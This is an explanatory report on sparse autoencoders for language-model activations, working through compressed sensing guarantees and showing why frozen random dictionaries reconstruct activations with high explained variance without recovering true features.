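# Compressed sensing and why random overcomplete dictionaries reconstruct neural network activations well

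## What are a sparse autoencoder, a random dictionary and explained variance?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list learned during training. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each direction an atom. They hope the atoms match things the larger network represents, such as legal terminology, a sentiment or the position of a chess piece.

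Two areas of mathematics bear on that hope. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, gives conditions under which one can recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. Sparse approximation has a less strict goal, which is to get close to a given vector by summing a few atoms, regardless of which atoms are used. When the dictionary consists of random directions, a close approximation does not imply that the original list has been recovered.

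### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called the activation, and we can treat it as an arrow in d-dimensional space. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304.

An activation is hard to interpret by looking at its numbers, or neurons, one at a time. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many neurons in language models respond to several things with no evident connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

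Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the explanation that motivates sparse autoencoders. In their account a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space and need not line up with any neuron. When several features are present, the activation is their sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero because most properties are absent from most pieces of text. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

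Some direct evidence supports the idea that a model's representations are sums of directions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, and the result was close to its representation of a single picture containing both. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the model's representations and absent in the raw pixels. The test doesn't show how many directions there are.

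A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with the others, and a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of the overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It causes less error when features are sparse. For example, two features can share a single line by pointing in opposite directions, so that a positive number signals the first and a negative number the second. If the two rarely occur together, one can read the first by keeping positive values and setting the rest to zero, and the second by flipping the sign and doing the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, as two such features become rarer, this kind of read-out captures nearly all the variance of both, while every purely linear read-out leaves at least half of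 it unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Each network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

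It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. For example, a network may have no more features than neurons and represent them in perpendicular directions, but if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to several features.

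If activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, then someone who finds those directions can list what the network represents on a given token, monitor one item on the list, or change that item without changing the rest. Older tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, return at most d directions. Describing a network in superposition would take more than d, which is why researchers are interested in overcomplete dictionaries, those with more atoms than dimensions.

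### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write x for the activation, z for the code and x̂ for the reconstruction. The SAE then consists of two lines:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each of the m atoms, so multiplying it by x produces m scores. The bias b_enc shifts the scores and the function f sets most of them to zero. What remains is the code, whose entries researchers often call latents. The second line is the decoder. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, and the reconstruction adds them up in the proportions that the code dictates, plus a constant offset b_dec. (Some versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which amounts to a different choice of b_enc.)

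A dictionary has many more atoms than the activations have dimensions, but each code uses only a small fraction of them. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 atoms, or 32 for every dimension, and trained SAEs with L0 between 80 and 320. L0, also written k, is the number of non-zero entries in a code, often averaged over tokens. At an L0 of 160, about one atom in 460 is active. Because the researcher chooses the number of atoms, m, it doesn't estimate how many features the network has.

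Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following quantity small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum over all d coordinates of the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. In the original recipe, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the code, known as the L1 penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. An SAE could halve the L1 penalty without making the code sparser by halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every atom, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at one.

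Sparse autoencoders commonly enforce sparsity in one of four ways. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty pushes more scores to zero. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models, keeps the k largest scores for each activation and discards the rest. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest scores across a batch of b activations, so one token can use more atoms than another while the average stays at k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged.

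The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that stay nonzero, which biases reconstructions towards values that are too small. TopK and BatchTopK need no such penalty, and they let the researcher set the sparsity in advance. JumpReLU instead penalizes the number of active latents, using an artificial gradient to handle the jumps, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the resource-intensive tuning needed to reach a particular L0. After training, a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with one global threshold, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains.

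Sparse coding is decades older than SAEs, and traditional methods run a separate optimisation to find the code for each signal. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass, which makes it practical on hundreds of millions of tokens, but it may miss the best code its dictionary allows. Shi and colleagues relay an argument for restricting the encoder in this way: a code that takes an elaborate search to find may depend on information that the network's own layers could not extract. The argument's proponents did not test it.

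### Explained variance, with an example

The squared error alone is hard to interpret, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiply every activation and reconstruction by ten and the error grows a hundredfold, although nothing of substance has changed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this reason for preferring explained variance (EV), which divides the error by the spread of the data:

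EV = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned the average every time would score 0.

In an invented example, four activations in two dimensions are (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, 3). Their average is (2, 2). The first differs from it by (2, −1), a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5. The other three squared distances are also 5, so the denominator, which is the average squared distance, is 5.

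Each activation may now have only one active atom, and the biases are zero. For an atom of length one, the best coefficient is its dot product with the activation, and the better atom is the one with the larger dot product. The table compares a dictionary of the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dictionary of the tilted atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each about 37 degrees from the nearest axis.

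| Activation | Reconstruction, axis atoms | Squared error | Reconstruction, tilted atoms | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | (3.04, 2.28) | 2.56 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | (1.92, 1.44) | 3.24 |
| (1, 4) | (0, 4) | 1 | (2.28, 3.04) | 2.56 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | (1.44, 1.92) | 3.24 |
| Mean | | 0.5 | | 2.9 |

The axis atoms reach an EV of 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90. The tilted atoms reach 1 − 2.9/5 = 0.42, even though neither lies along an axis. The atoms' directions matter, since replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the EV to 0.21. These numbers don't carry over to language models, because one atom for two dimensions is a much higher ratio than 160 for 2,304.

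EV can be negative. An SAE that reconstructed all four activations as (0, 0) would have a mean squared error of 13 and an EV of −1.6. EV also combines all directions into one score, weighting each by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses that variation. The score depends only on x and x̂, not on the atoms or the code.

### Freezing the decoder at random directions

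A random dictionary is a W_dec whose columns, called atoms, are drawn at random. Korznikov and colleagues drew them in two ways. Isotropic atoms are equally likely to point in any direction. Covariance-matched atoms come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens, so they tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most. They then rescaled every atom of both kinds to length one.

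An isotropic atom is usually almost perpendicular to any particular feature's direction. Its squared cosines with d perpendicular directions add up to one, so by symmetry its squared cosine with any given direction averages 1/d. With d at 2,304, the typical cosine is about 1/48, or 0.02. This figure follows from the definition and is not a measurement from a paper. Covariance-matched atoms carry some information about the data, but only about its overall shape.

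Researchers freeze the decoder by putting such atoms into W_dec at the start and never updating them. The encoder still trains, on the same 500 million tokens as the ordinary SAE used for comparison. It learns which atoms to switch on for each activation and how strongly, but it cannot change an atom's direction to match a feature. The language model itself is trained as usual, whereas in another control in the literature, researchers train a normal SAE on a transformer with random weights.

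Random directions can reconstruct a good deal of the data, even with few atoms active. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with a frozen random decoder reached an explained variance of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports substantial scores for random atoms on vectors that describe the Earth's surface pixel by pixel. These results count against treating good reconstruction under tight sparsity as a sign that an SAE has found the right directions. It had been treated that way because, with so few atoms active, any misalignment was expected to damage the reconstruction badly.

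## What does compressed sensing guarantee, and do random dictionaries of this size qualify?

Compressed sensing is the obvious place to look for an explanation of these scores, because it is a theory of sparse codes in which random matrices do about as well as any others. Candès, Romberg and Tao, along with Donoho, set it out in 2006 papers as a way to take fewer measurements of a signal. One application is MRI, where fewer measurements make scans shorter.

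We can check the theorems' numerical conditions at the size of a real SAE. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues have d = 2,304 and m = 73,728, with a typical sparsity of k = 160. At that size, the strictest condition covers codes with four active atoms, and the loosest covers codes with more than 300. All of the conditions also assume that the signal was built from a few atoms of the dictionary. This assumption fails for a language model's activations and a random dictionary, regardless of d, m and k.

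### The recovery problem and L1 minimisation

Let D be the matrix whose m columns are the atoms, each of length one, and let s be a code with at most k non-zero entries. The signal is

y = Ds

The problem is to find s given D and y. In the classical setting, y is a short list of measurements and s is the long description of an image or a sound. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same equation to describe superposition, where y is the activation, the columns of D are the feature directions, and s contains the feature strengths. For an SAE, D corresponds to the decoder matrix W_dec.

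There are d = 2,304 equations and m = 73,728 unknowns, so infinitely many codes produce the same y. But when D has random Gaussian entries, 2k + 1 rows are enough to ensure that only one k-sparse code fits (Donoho and Tanner, 2005, *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*). With 2,304 rows, k could be as high as 1,151. Finding that code by brute force, however, means trying different sets of atoms, and there are about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 160 atoms from 73,728 (calculated here).

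L1 minimisation replaces this search with a problem that a computer can solve. Among all the codes that reproduce y exactly, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

minimise ‖ŝ‖₁ = |ŝ₁| + |ŝ₂| + … + |ŝ_m|, subject to Dŝ = y

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

A small invented example shows why minimising the sum of absolute values tends to produce sparse codes. Suppose there are three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and y is the third atom. The codes (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both reproduce y, as does any weighted average of them. Minimising the sum of squares gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which uses all three atoms, because squaring makes several small entries add up to less than one large one. Absolute values don't shrink small entries in this way. They sum to 1 for (0, 0, 1), 1.4 for (0.6,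 0.8, 0) and something in between for every weighted average, so L1 minimisation returns the code with one active atom.

L1 minimisation can also return the wrong code. Suppose the true code is (1, 1, 0), so that y = (1, 1). This code has an L1 norm of 2, but (0.25, 0, 1.25) produces the same y with an L1 norm of only 1.5, so L1 minimisation returns that instead. The returned code reconstructs y perfectly and has the right number of active atoms, but it has the wrong set of atoms and the wrong coefficients. The theorems of compressed sensing give conditions under which this cannot happen.

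Real measurements contain noise, so in practice we require only that Dŝ lie within some distance ε of y. For a suitable λ, this is equivalent to minimising ‖y − Dŝ‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁, which is the original SAE loss with the decoder held fixed and no encoder to restrict the code.

### The coherence guarantee covers about four atoms

The oldest kind of guarantee depends on the most similar pair of atoms. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them:

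μ = max |aᵢ · aⱼ|, over all pairs with i ≠ j

(Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, use the same word for a different quantity, which compares the elements of two separate bases.) If

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly.

The proof is short. Any rival code that gives the same y has the form s + h, where Dh = 0. Take the inner product of Dh with one atom aᵢ. The result is zero, and it is also hᵢ plus the sum of (aᵢ · aⱼ)hⱼ over all the other atoms. No cosine in that sum exceeds μ, so |hᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute entries of h, which rearranges to

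|hᵢ| ≤ ‖h‖₁ × μ / (1 + μ)

The change h must therefore be spread over many atoms. When k is below the bound, less than half of h's L1 norm falls on the k active atoms of s. Moving from s to s + h can lower the L1 norm by at most that amount on the active atoms, but raises it by the larger remainder on atoms that were at zero, so s + h always has a larger L1 norm than s.

The three-atom example has a coherence of 0.8, the dot product of (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8). The bound is (1 + 1/0.8)/2, or about 1.1, so it guarantees recovery with one active atom but not with two, which agrees with the two cases above.

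In the Gemma-sized dictionary, the typical cosine between two isotropic atoms is again about 0.02. Coherence depends on the worst pair, however, and there are 2.7 billion pairs. Cosines between random directions in so many dimensions follow a nearly normal distribution with standard deviation 1/48, and the largest of 2.7 billion such draws lies a little over six standard deviations out. This puts the coherence at about 0.13. The bound is then (1 + 7.7)/2, or about 4.3, and the guarantee covers codes with up to four active atoms. (These figures, like the others below for which no paper is named, are calculated here.)

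A cleverly designed dictionary would not get close to 160 either. The squared inner products among m unit vectors in d dimensions, each vector's product with itself included, must add up to at least m²/d. Subtract the m products of atoms with themselves, average over the remaining pairs, and some pair must have a cosine of at least

√( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

This lower limit on coherence is called the Welch bound. For d = 2,304 and m = 73,728 it equals 0.0205, and putting that value into the guarantee gives k < 24.9. The coherence guarantee therefore cannot cover more than 24 active atoms for any dictionary of this size, random or trained.

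The Welch bound also shows how evenly random atoms spread out. Their root-mean-square cosine is 0.0208, barely above 0.0205, the minimum for any dictionary of this size. Only the most extreme pairs are much worse, by a factor of about six. The coherence guarantee treats every pair of active atoms as if it were as bad as the worst pair in the whole dictionary, so it is very pessimistic about a typical set of active atoms.

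### The restricted isometry property also fails at 160

Candès and Tao (2005), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, worked with a condition on whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. The restricted isometry constant of order k, written δ_k, is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖s‖² ≤ ‖Ds‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖s‖²

holds for every k-sparse code s. A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) when this constant is comfortably below one. In other words, turning a sparse code into a signal hardly changes its length. No matrix with fewer rows than columns can do this for all codes, since it sends some non-zero codes to zero, but it can do it for the sparse ones. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner describe RIP as the dominant tool for analysing recovery algorithms.

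Recovering k active atoms depends on the restricted isometry constant of order 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse codes has up to 2k non-zero entries. If D roughly preserves the length of every such difference, two different codes can't produce the same signal, and codes that are far apart produce signals that are far apart.

The best-known theorem comes from Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, a short note that improved on earlier estimates. As Candès and Wakin state it, if

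δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

then the code ŝ that L1 minimisation finds from noisy measurements satisfies

‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ C₀ ‖s − s_k‖₁ / √k + C₁ε

Here s_k is the true code with everything but its k largest entries set to zero, and ε bounds the length of the noise. If the code is exactly k-sparse and there is no noise, both terms vanish and recovery is exact. Otherwise, the small entries left out of s_k and the noise each add an error at most proportional to their size. The constants are moderate, with C₀ at most 5.5 and C₁ at most 6 when δ_2k is 1/4. In one test, Candès and Wakin recovered a list of 512 numbers, 64 of them non-zero, from 256 noisy measurements with an error of about 1.3ε, well inside the bound.

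Later work relaxed the condition by raising the threshold. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) lists 0.4531 and 0.472 among the later values, and *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives 0.473 as the best known at the time. Levine credits Cai and Zhang with the sharp threshold, 1/√2, or about 0.707.

Random matrices enter because nobody knows how to construct large matrices with comparably good RIP constants by design, while drawing them at random works with overwhelming probability. Candès and Wakin list several recipes, including Gaussian entries, random signs, and columns drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The last of these is exactly how one draws an isotropic random dictionary. All of them satisfy RIP once

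d ≥ C k log(m/k)

for some constant C that depends on the recipe. They add that no other matrix, paired with any recovery method, could achieve the same guarantee with substantially fewer rows. The number of atoms appears only inside the logarithm, so a space can hold codes over a very large dictionary as long as few atoms are active at once.

For the Gemma-sized dictionary, k log(m/k) is 160 × ln(460.8), or about 981, and d is 2.3 times as large. Whether d is large enough depends on C, and Candès and Wakin don't give a value for it. Computing the exact RIP constant of a large matrix is intractable because it requires checking every set of 2k atoms. Ruling RIP out is much easier, because it takes only one set of atoms that violates the condition.

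Take any 320 atoms, the 2k that the theorem needs for k = 160. The squared length of a combination of them, relative to the squared length of its code, ranges between the smallest and the largest squared singular value of the matrix they form. For n random directions in d dimensions those extremes lie close to

(1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))²

With n = 320 and d = 2,304, √(n/d) is 0.373 and the extremes are 0.39 and 1.88. Some combination of these 320 atoms is therefore 88% larger in squared length than its code, so δ₃₂₀ is at least 0.88. This is more than twice the 0.414 that Candès's theorem allows and also exceeds the sharp limit of 0.707. Nearly any 320 atoms from the dictionary would give the same figures, and the worst set would deviate further.

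By the same formula, k would have to fall to about 41 for a typical set of 2k atoms to stay within 0.414, or to about 108 for it to stay within 0.707. RIP requires every set to stay within the bound, so the true limits on k are lower. The formula also implies that C must be at least about 7 for a dictionary of this size, and the ratio of 2.3 is well below that.

The RIP condition is sufficient for recovery, so failing it doesn't show that recovery fails. The guarantee also covers every sparse code, including codes an adversary might choose with full knowledge of D.

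### Most codes with 160 active atoms are recoverable

Donoho and Tanner instead used geometry to work out how often L1 minimisation succeeds. The codes with ‖s‖₁ ≤ 1 form a many-sided solid in m dimensions called a cross-polytope. Each pattern of active atoms and signs corresponds to one of its faces. Multiplying by D projects the solid into d dimensions, and some faces end up in the interior. L1 minimisation recovers the codes on a face exactly when that face is still on the surface after the projection. The fraction of patterns it can recover is therefore the fraction of faces that stay on the surface.

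The fraction changes abruptly. As k grows with d and m fixed, nearly all patterns survive up to a threshold, and beyond it a substantial share do not. When m is much larger than d, the threshold lies near

k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d))

For the Gemma-sized dictionary, m/d is 32, so the threshold is 2,304/(2 ln 32), or about 332 active atoms. A code with 160 active atoms has less than half that number. If an activation were a noiseless sum of 160 atoms from a known random dictionary, L1 minimisation would almost always recover exactly those atoms and their coefficients.

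SAE codes are normally non-negative, because the encoder sets negative scores to zero. For non-negative codes, a simplex (a higher-dimensional relative of the triangle) replaces the cross-polytope. The thresholds for signed and non-negative codes differ at moderate ratios. At d/m = 1/2, k can reach about 0.56d for non-negative codes but only 0.38d for signed ones. Donoho and Tanner proved that the two thresholds have the same leading behaviour as d/m shrinks.

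The approximation needs checking here. The comparison that Donoho and Tanner plot between it and the exact thresholds runs over values of d/m from 0.001 to 0.01, and this dictionary has 0.031. An equivalent form of the exact thresholds is easy to evaluate. With φ and Φ the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution,

k/d = max over u > 0 of [1 − c(m/d)g(u)] / [1 + u² − c·g(u)], where g(u) = (1 + u²)Φ(−u) − uφ(u)

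and c is 2 for signed codes and 1 for non-negative ones. At d/m = 1/2 this reproduces Donoho and Tanner's published values to within 0.001. At m/d = 32 it gives k/d = 0.137 for signed codes and 0.164 for non-negative ones, or about 315 and 378 atoms. The simple formula's 332 falls between the two.

The distinction matters at the upper end of the range that Korznikov and colleagues used. An L0 of 320 is slightly above the threshold for signed codes but below the one for non-negative codes, so requiring non-negative coefficients would change recovery from doubtful to likely.

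The thresholds describe the limit of very large problems with Gaussian matrices. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested how far they carry over by running millions of linear programs with several kinds of random matrix. The transitions looked the same for all of them. A careful statistical analysis rejected exact agreement at finite sizes, but the discrepancies shrank as the problems grew. With only 200 unknowns, the theoretical curve was close to the line where half of the attempts succeeded. Rescaling Gaussian atoms to length one should make little difference for an SAE-sized dictionary, since the lengths of Gaussian vectors in 2,304 dimensions vary by only about 1.5%.

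Covariance-matched atoms concentrate in the directions in which activations vary most. This raises the cosines between them and makes the dictionary behave as if it had fewer dimensions. The figures for isotropic atoms are therefore too optimistic for covariance-matched atoms, by an amount that depends on the covariance.

Donoho and Tanner also derived stricter thresholds, below which L1 minimisation recovers every code rather than most. The table compares these with the other conditions. All entries were calculated for this report, for isotropic atoms with d = 2,304 and m = 73,728.

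| Condition | Codes covered | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a random dictionary | Every code | 4 |
| Coherence at the Welch bound | Every code | 24 |
| RIP constant of order 2k below √2 − 1 | Every code, with noise | At most about 41 |
| RIP constant of order 2k below 1/√2 | Every code | At most about 108 |
| Donoho–Tanner, strict version, signed | Every code | Below about 147 |
| Donoho–Tanner, strict version, non-negative | Every non-negative code | Below about 193 |
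| Donoho–Tanner, typical case, signed | Nearly all codes | About 315 |
| Donoho–Tanner, typical case, non-negative | Nearly all non-negative codes | About 378 |
| Exhaustive search | Every code, with no practical algorithm | 1,151 |

The two strict Donoho–Tanner entries come from formulas that approach the true thresholds slowly from above, so the real limits could be much lower. Recovery is therefore not guaranteed for every code at k = 160. The typical-case figures, which are the relevant ones for an ordinary code, are favourable.

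Candès and Wakin mention a practical rule of about four measurements for each non-zero entry, and in their example 96,000 measurements recover a megapixel image with 25,000 non-zero coefficients. This rule shouldn't be applied to SAEs unchanged, because by Donoho and Tanner's formula the requirement grows with the overcompleteness of the dictionary. At 32 atoms per dimension, the formula requires about seven dimensions (2 ln 32) for each active atom, and an SAE with k = 160 has fourteen.

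### Activations were not built from the random atoms

So a random dictionary of this size does qualify, in the typical case, for recovering sparse codes written in its own atoms. The result applies to a language model only if its activations have such a code. Every theorem above assumes that y = Ds, where D is known and s is sparse. In other words, y was produced by combining a few columns of D, and the task is to identify those columns. A language model's activations were not produced this way from the columns of a frozen random decoder.

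In compressed sensing, a camera or scanner uses a random matrix to measure the signal. The measurements are therefore combinations of the matrix's columns, and whoever reconstructs the signal knows the matrix. Candès and Wakin describe random measurements as universal, in that the designer of the device need not know in which basis the signal will be sparse. Reconstructing the signal does require that basis. A researcher who starts with activations is trying to reconstruct the signal without knowing the basis, and a random decoder doesn't supply it.

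The error bound for nearly sparse codes does not help here. The 73,728 random atoms span the whole space, so every activation equals Ds for some code s, but s is generally far from sparse. A single feature direction has a cosine of only about 0.09 with the best-aligned random atom, so even an activation with one active feature needs many atoms to describe it exactly.

The error bound then becomes useless. For an activation of length one, the shortest exact code has a length of about 0.18 and is spread over nearly all 73,728 entries, whose absolute values add up to about 38. Even if this dictionary met the RIP condition, which it doesn't, the bound with k = 160 and C₀ = 5.5 would allow an error of about 16, some 90 times the length of the code.

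If superposition is right, compressed sensing applies instead to the matrix whose columns are the network's real feature directions. If there were 73,728 of these directions, about as well spread as random ones, and 160 were active at a time, then by the Donoho–Tanner threshold the activation would contain enough information to recover every feature's strength. This makes superposition more plausible as a way for a network to store information. However, as Levine points out, compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary is known, and a trained network doesn't come with a list of its feature directions. Finding the directions and the codes together is a separate problem, called dictionary learning, which has more demanding conditions.

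The SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained with a frozen random decoder thus scored 0.58 by finding some code whose reconstruction came fairly close to the activation. This was not successful recovery, because there was no sparse code in the random atoms to recover.

### Near-orthogonality survives

One ingredient of the theorems is that the dictionary's atoms are nearly perpendicular to one another. Isotropic random atoms have this property regardless of where the signal came from.

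With exactly perpendicular atoms, reading a code would need no optimisation at all. The inner product of the signal with each atom would be that atom's coefficient. With nearly perpendicular atoms the inner product is the coefficient plus interference:

aᵢ · y = sᵢ + the sum of (aᵢ · aⱼ)sⱼ over the other active atoms

Levine gives a small example with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, the inner product of their sum with either one is 1.31, of which 0.31 comes from the other neighbour. In 2,304 dimensions each such contribution is far smaller, but there are more of them, and they partly cancel because their signs are random.

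Suppose an activation is the sum of ten random atoms, each with a coefficient of 1. Interference from the other atoms changes each atom's inner product with the activation by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about √(10/2,304), or 0.07. The inner products of the ten active atoms are close to 1, while the highest among the 73,718 inactive atoms is about 0.28. Keeping the ten highest therefore identifies the right atoms, even though the coherence guarantee covers fewer than ten.

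With 160 active atoms, the standard deviation rises to 0.26. That is still small compared with a coefficient of 1, so each inner product is a usable rough estimate. But there are over 73,000 inactive atoms, and some of them now score above 1 by chance. Keeping the 160 highest scores would select about 114 of the right atoms and 46 wrong ones. L1 minimisation would typically get all 160 right from the same activation, because it accounts for the overlaps between atoms instead of treating each inner product separately. An SAE encoder whose rows are the atoms would behave like the method that keeps the highest scores, except for any errors its biases and thresholds could correct.

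Even when there is no true code, the inner product of an activation with an atom is the best coefficient for that atom used alone, and its square is the resulting reduction in squared error. If the atoms were exactly perpendicular, the reductions from several of them would add up, and this remains roughly true for a modest number of nearly perpendicular atoms because each captures little of what the others capture.

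## Why can random directions approximate a vector that was not built from them?

Recovery has one right answer, the code that produced the signal, while approximation accepts any sparse code whose reconstruction is close enough. Jeong and Kim (2009) draw this distinction in *Sparse Linear Representation* and add that a good dictionary should allow several codes with similar errors. Having several such codes makes a good approximation easier to find, though it would make the true code hard to identify in a recovery problem.

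Recovery and approximation both fit the equation y = Ds + e, but e is measurement noise in recovery, while in approximation it is the part of y that the chosen code does not reproduce.

Jeong and Kim compare the two problems to the two halves of information theory. In channel coding, a sender transmits one codeword from an agreed list, noise corrupts it, and the receiver must work out which codeword was sent. The codewords should be far apart, so that noise rarely turns one into another. In source coding, or lossy compression, a compressor stores the number of a codeword close to an arbitrary signal. This requires a list that leaves no gaps, though several codewords can lie near the same signal without harm. They consider the parallel mostly conceptual. For instance, a compressor can use one list repeatedly to describe the signal, then the remaining error, then the error after that. But if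 several senders with equally strong signals share one list on the same channel, the receiver can't tell who sent what, even without noise.

Enlarging a dictionary improves approximation but makes it harder to recover the atoms that built the signal. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this in two dimensions with one active atom. With three atoms, a sparse signal must lie on one of three lines, which is a real restriction. With 100 atoms, the lines still have no area, but nearly every point in the plane is close to one of them. Fletcher and colleagues also estimate the chance of picking the wrong atom for a noisy signal built from a single atom of a random dictionary. If the noise stays fixed, this estimate tends to one as the dictionary grows, while the approximation error can be made arbitrarily small.

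A dictionary the size of an SAE's offers an enormous number of alternatives. Take the Gemma-2-2B sizes again, with d = 2,304, m = 73,728 and k = 160, and measure the activation from its mean, which the decoder's constant offset supplies. Explained variance is then the share of squared length that the reconstruction captures. If we pick 160 atoms without looking at the activation and give them the best possible coefficients, they capture 160/2,304 of its squared length on average, or 7%. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, use the exact distribution of this share, which is a Beta distribution. By that distribution, only about one set in 10²²³ captures half or more. But there are 10⁴⁹⁴ sets to choose from, so a random dictionary contains, on average, about 10²⁷¹ sets of 160 atoms that reconstruct a given activation with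 an EV of at least 0.5. (This count, like the other figures below for which no paper is named, is calculated here.)

### Scoring every atom once

The least compute-intensive way to look for a good set of atoms is to score each atom against the activation once and keep the highest-scoring ones. A TopK SAE does this if its encoder rows are the atoms scaled by a common factor. Such an SAE needs no training, and a short calculation gives its EV.

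*Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) proves that the inner products of a unit vector with independent Gaussian atoms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This holds for any unit vector, including an activation x rescaled to length one, as long as the atoms were drawn independently of it. Rescaling the atoms to length one divides the inner products by about √d, so each score zᵢ = aᵢ · x behaves like a draw from N(0, 1/d).

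The encoder keeps the k largest of m scores. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The cutoff, in units of 1/√d, is then the t for which

Q(t) = k/m

For the Gemma-sized dictionary k/m is 0.00217, which puts t at 2.85. Scores above the cutoff have a known mean square. With φ for the normal density, the squares of the selected scores add up to about

A = (k/d) × (1 + t·φ(t)/Q(t))

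The bracket equals 9.97 here, so A is 0.0694 × 9.97, or 0.69.

If the selected atoms were perpendicular to one another, A would be the EV. They overlap slightly, which lowers it. Split each selected atom into a part along x, of length zᵢ, and a part perpendicular to x, of length close to one. When we add up the atoms weighted by their scores, the parts along x all point the same way and sum to A. The perpendicular parts point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add instead, and these also sum to about A. Multiplying the whole reconstruction by a common factor c gives a squared error of

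(1 − cA)² + c²A

The first term is the shortfall along x and the second is the unwanted perpendicular part. The best factor is c = 1/(1 + A), which leaves an error of 1/(1 + A), so that

EV = A / (1 + A)

With A at 0.69, the EV is 0.41. The scaling matters because with c = 1 the EV would be only A(1 − A) = 0.21.

Each atom contributes very little. A selected atom has a cosine of about 0.066 with the activation, or an angle of 86 degrees, and would reduce the squared error by about 0.4% if used alone. But all 160 selected atoms point slightly towards the activation, so their sum has a cosine of 0.64 with it, which gives an EV of 0.64² ≈ 0.41.

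The formula depends only on d, m and k, not on which directions the activations favour or how many features, if any, they contain. Isotropic atoms are spread evenly over all directions, so every vector has about the same number of atoms at each angle from it. The same untrained SAE would therefore score 0.41 on language-model activations, on image data of the same dimension or on pure noise. The result doesn't apply to covariance-matched atoms, which favour some directions over others.

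A better choice of coefficients helps a little. Instead of using the scores with a common scaling, we can keep the same atoms and fit their coefficients by least squares. The perpendicular parts then partly cancel. There are k coefficients to adjust in d dimensions, and the effect is to replace A in the formula for EV by about

A / (1 − k/d)

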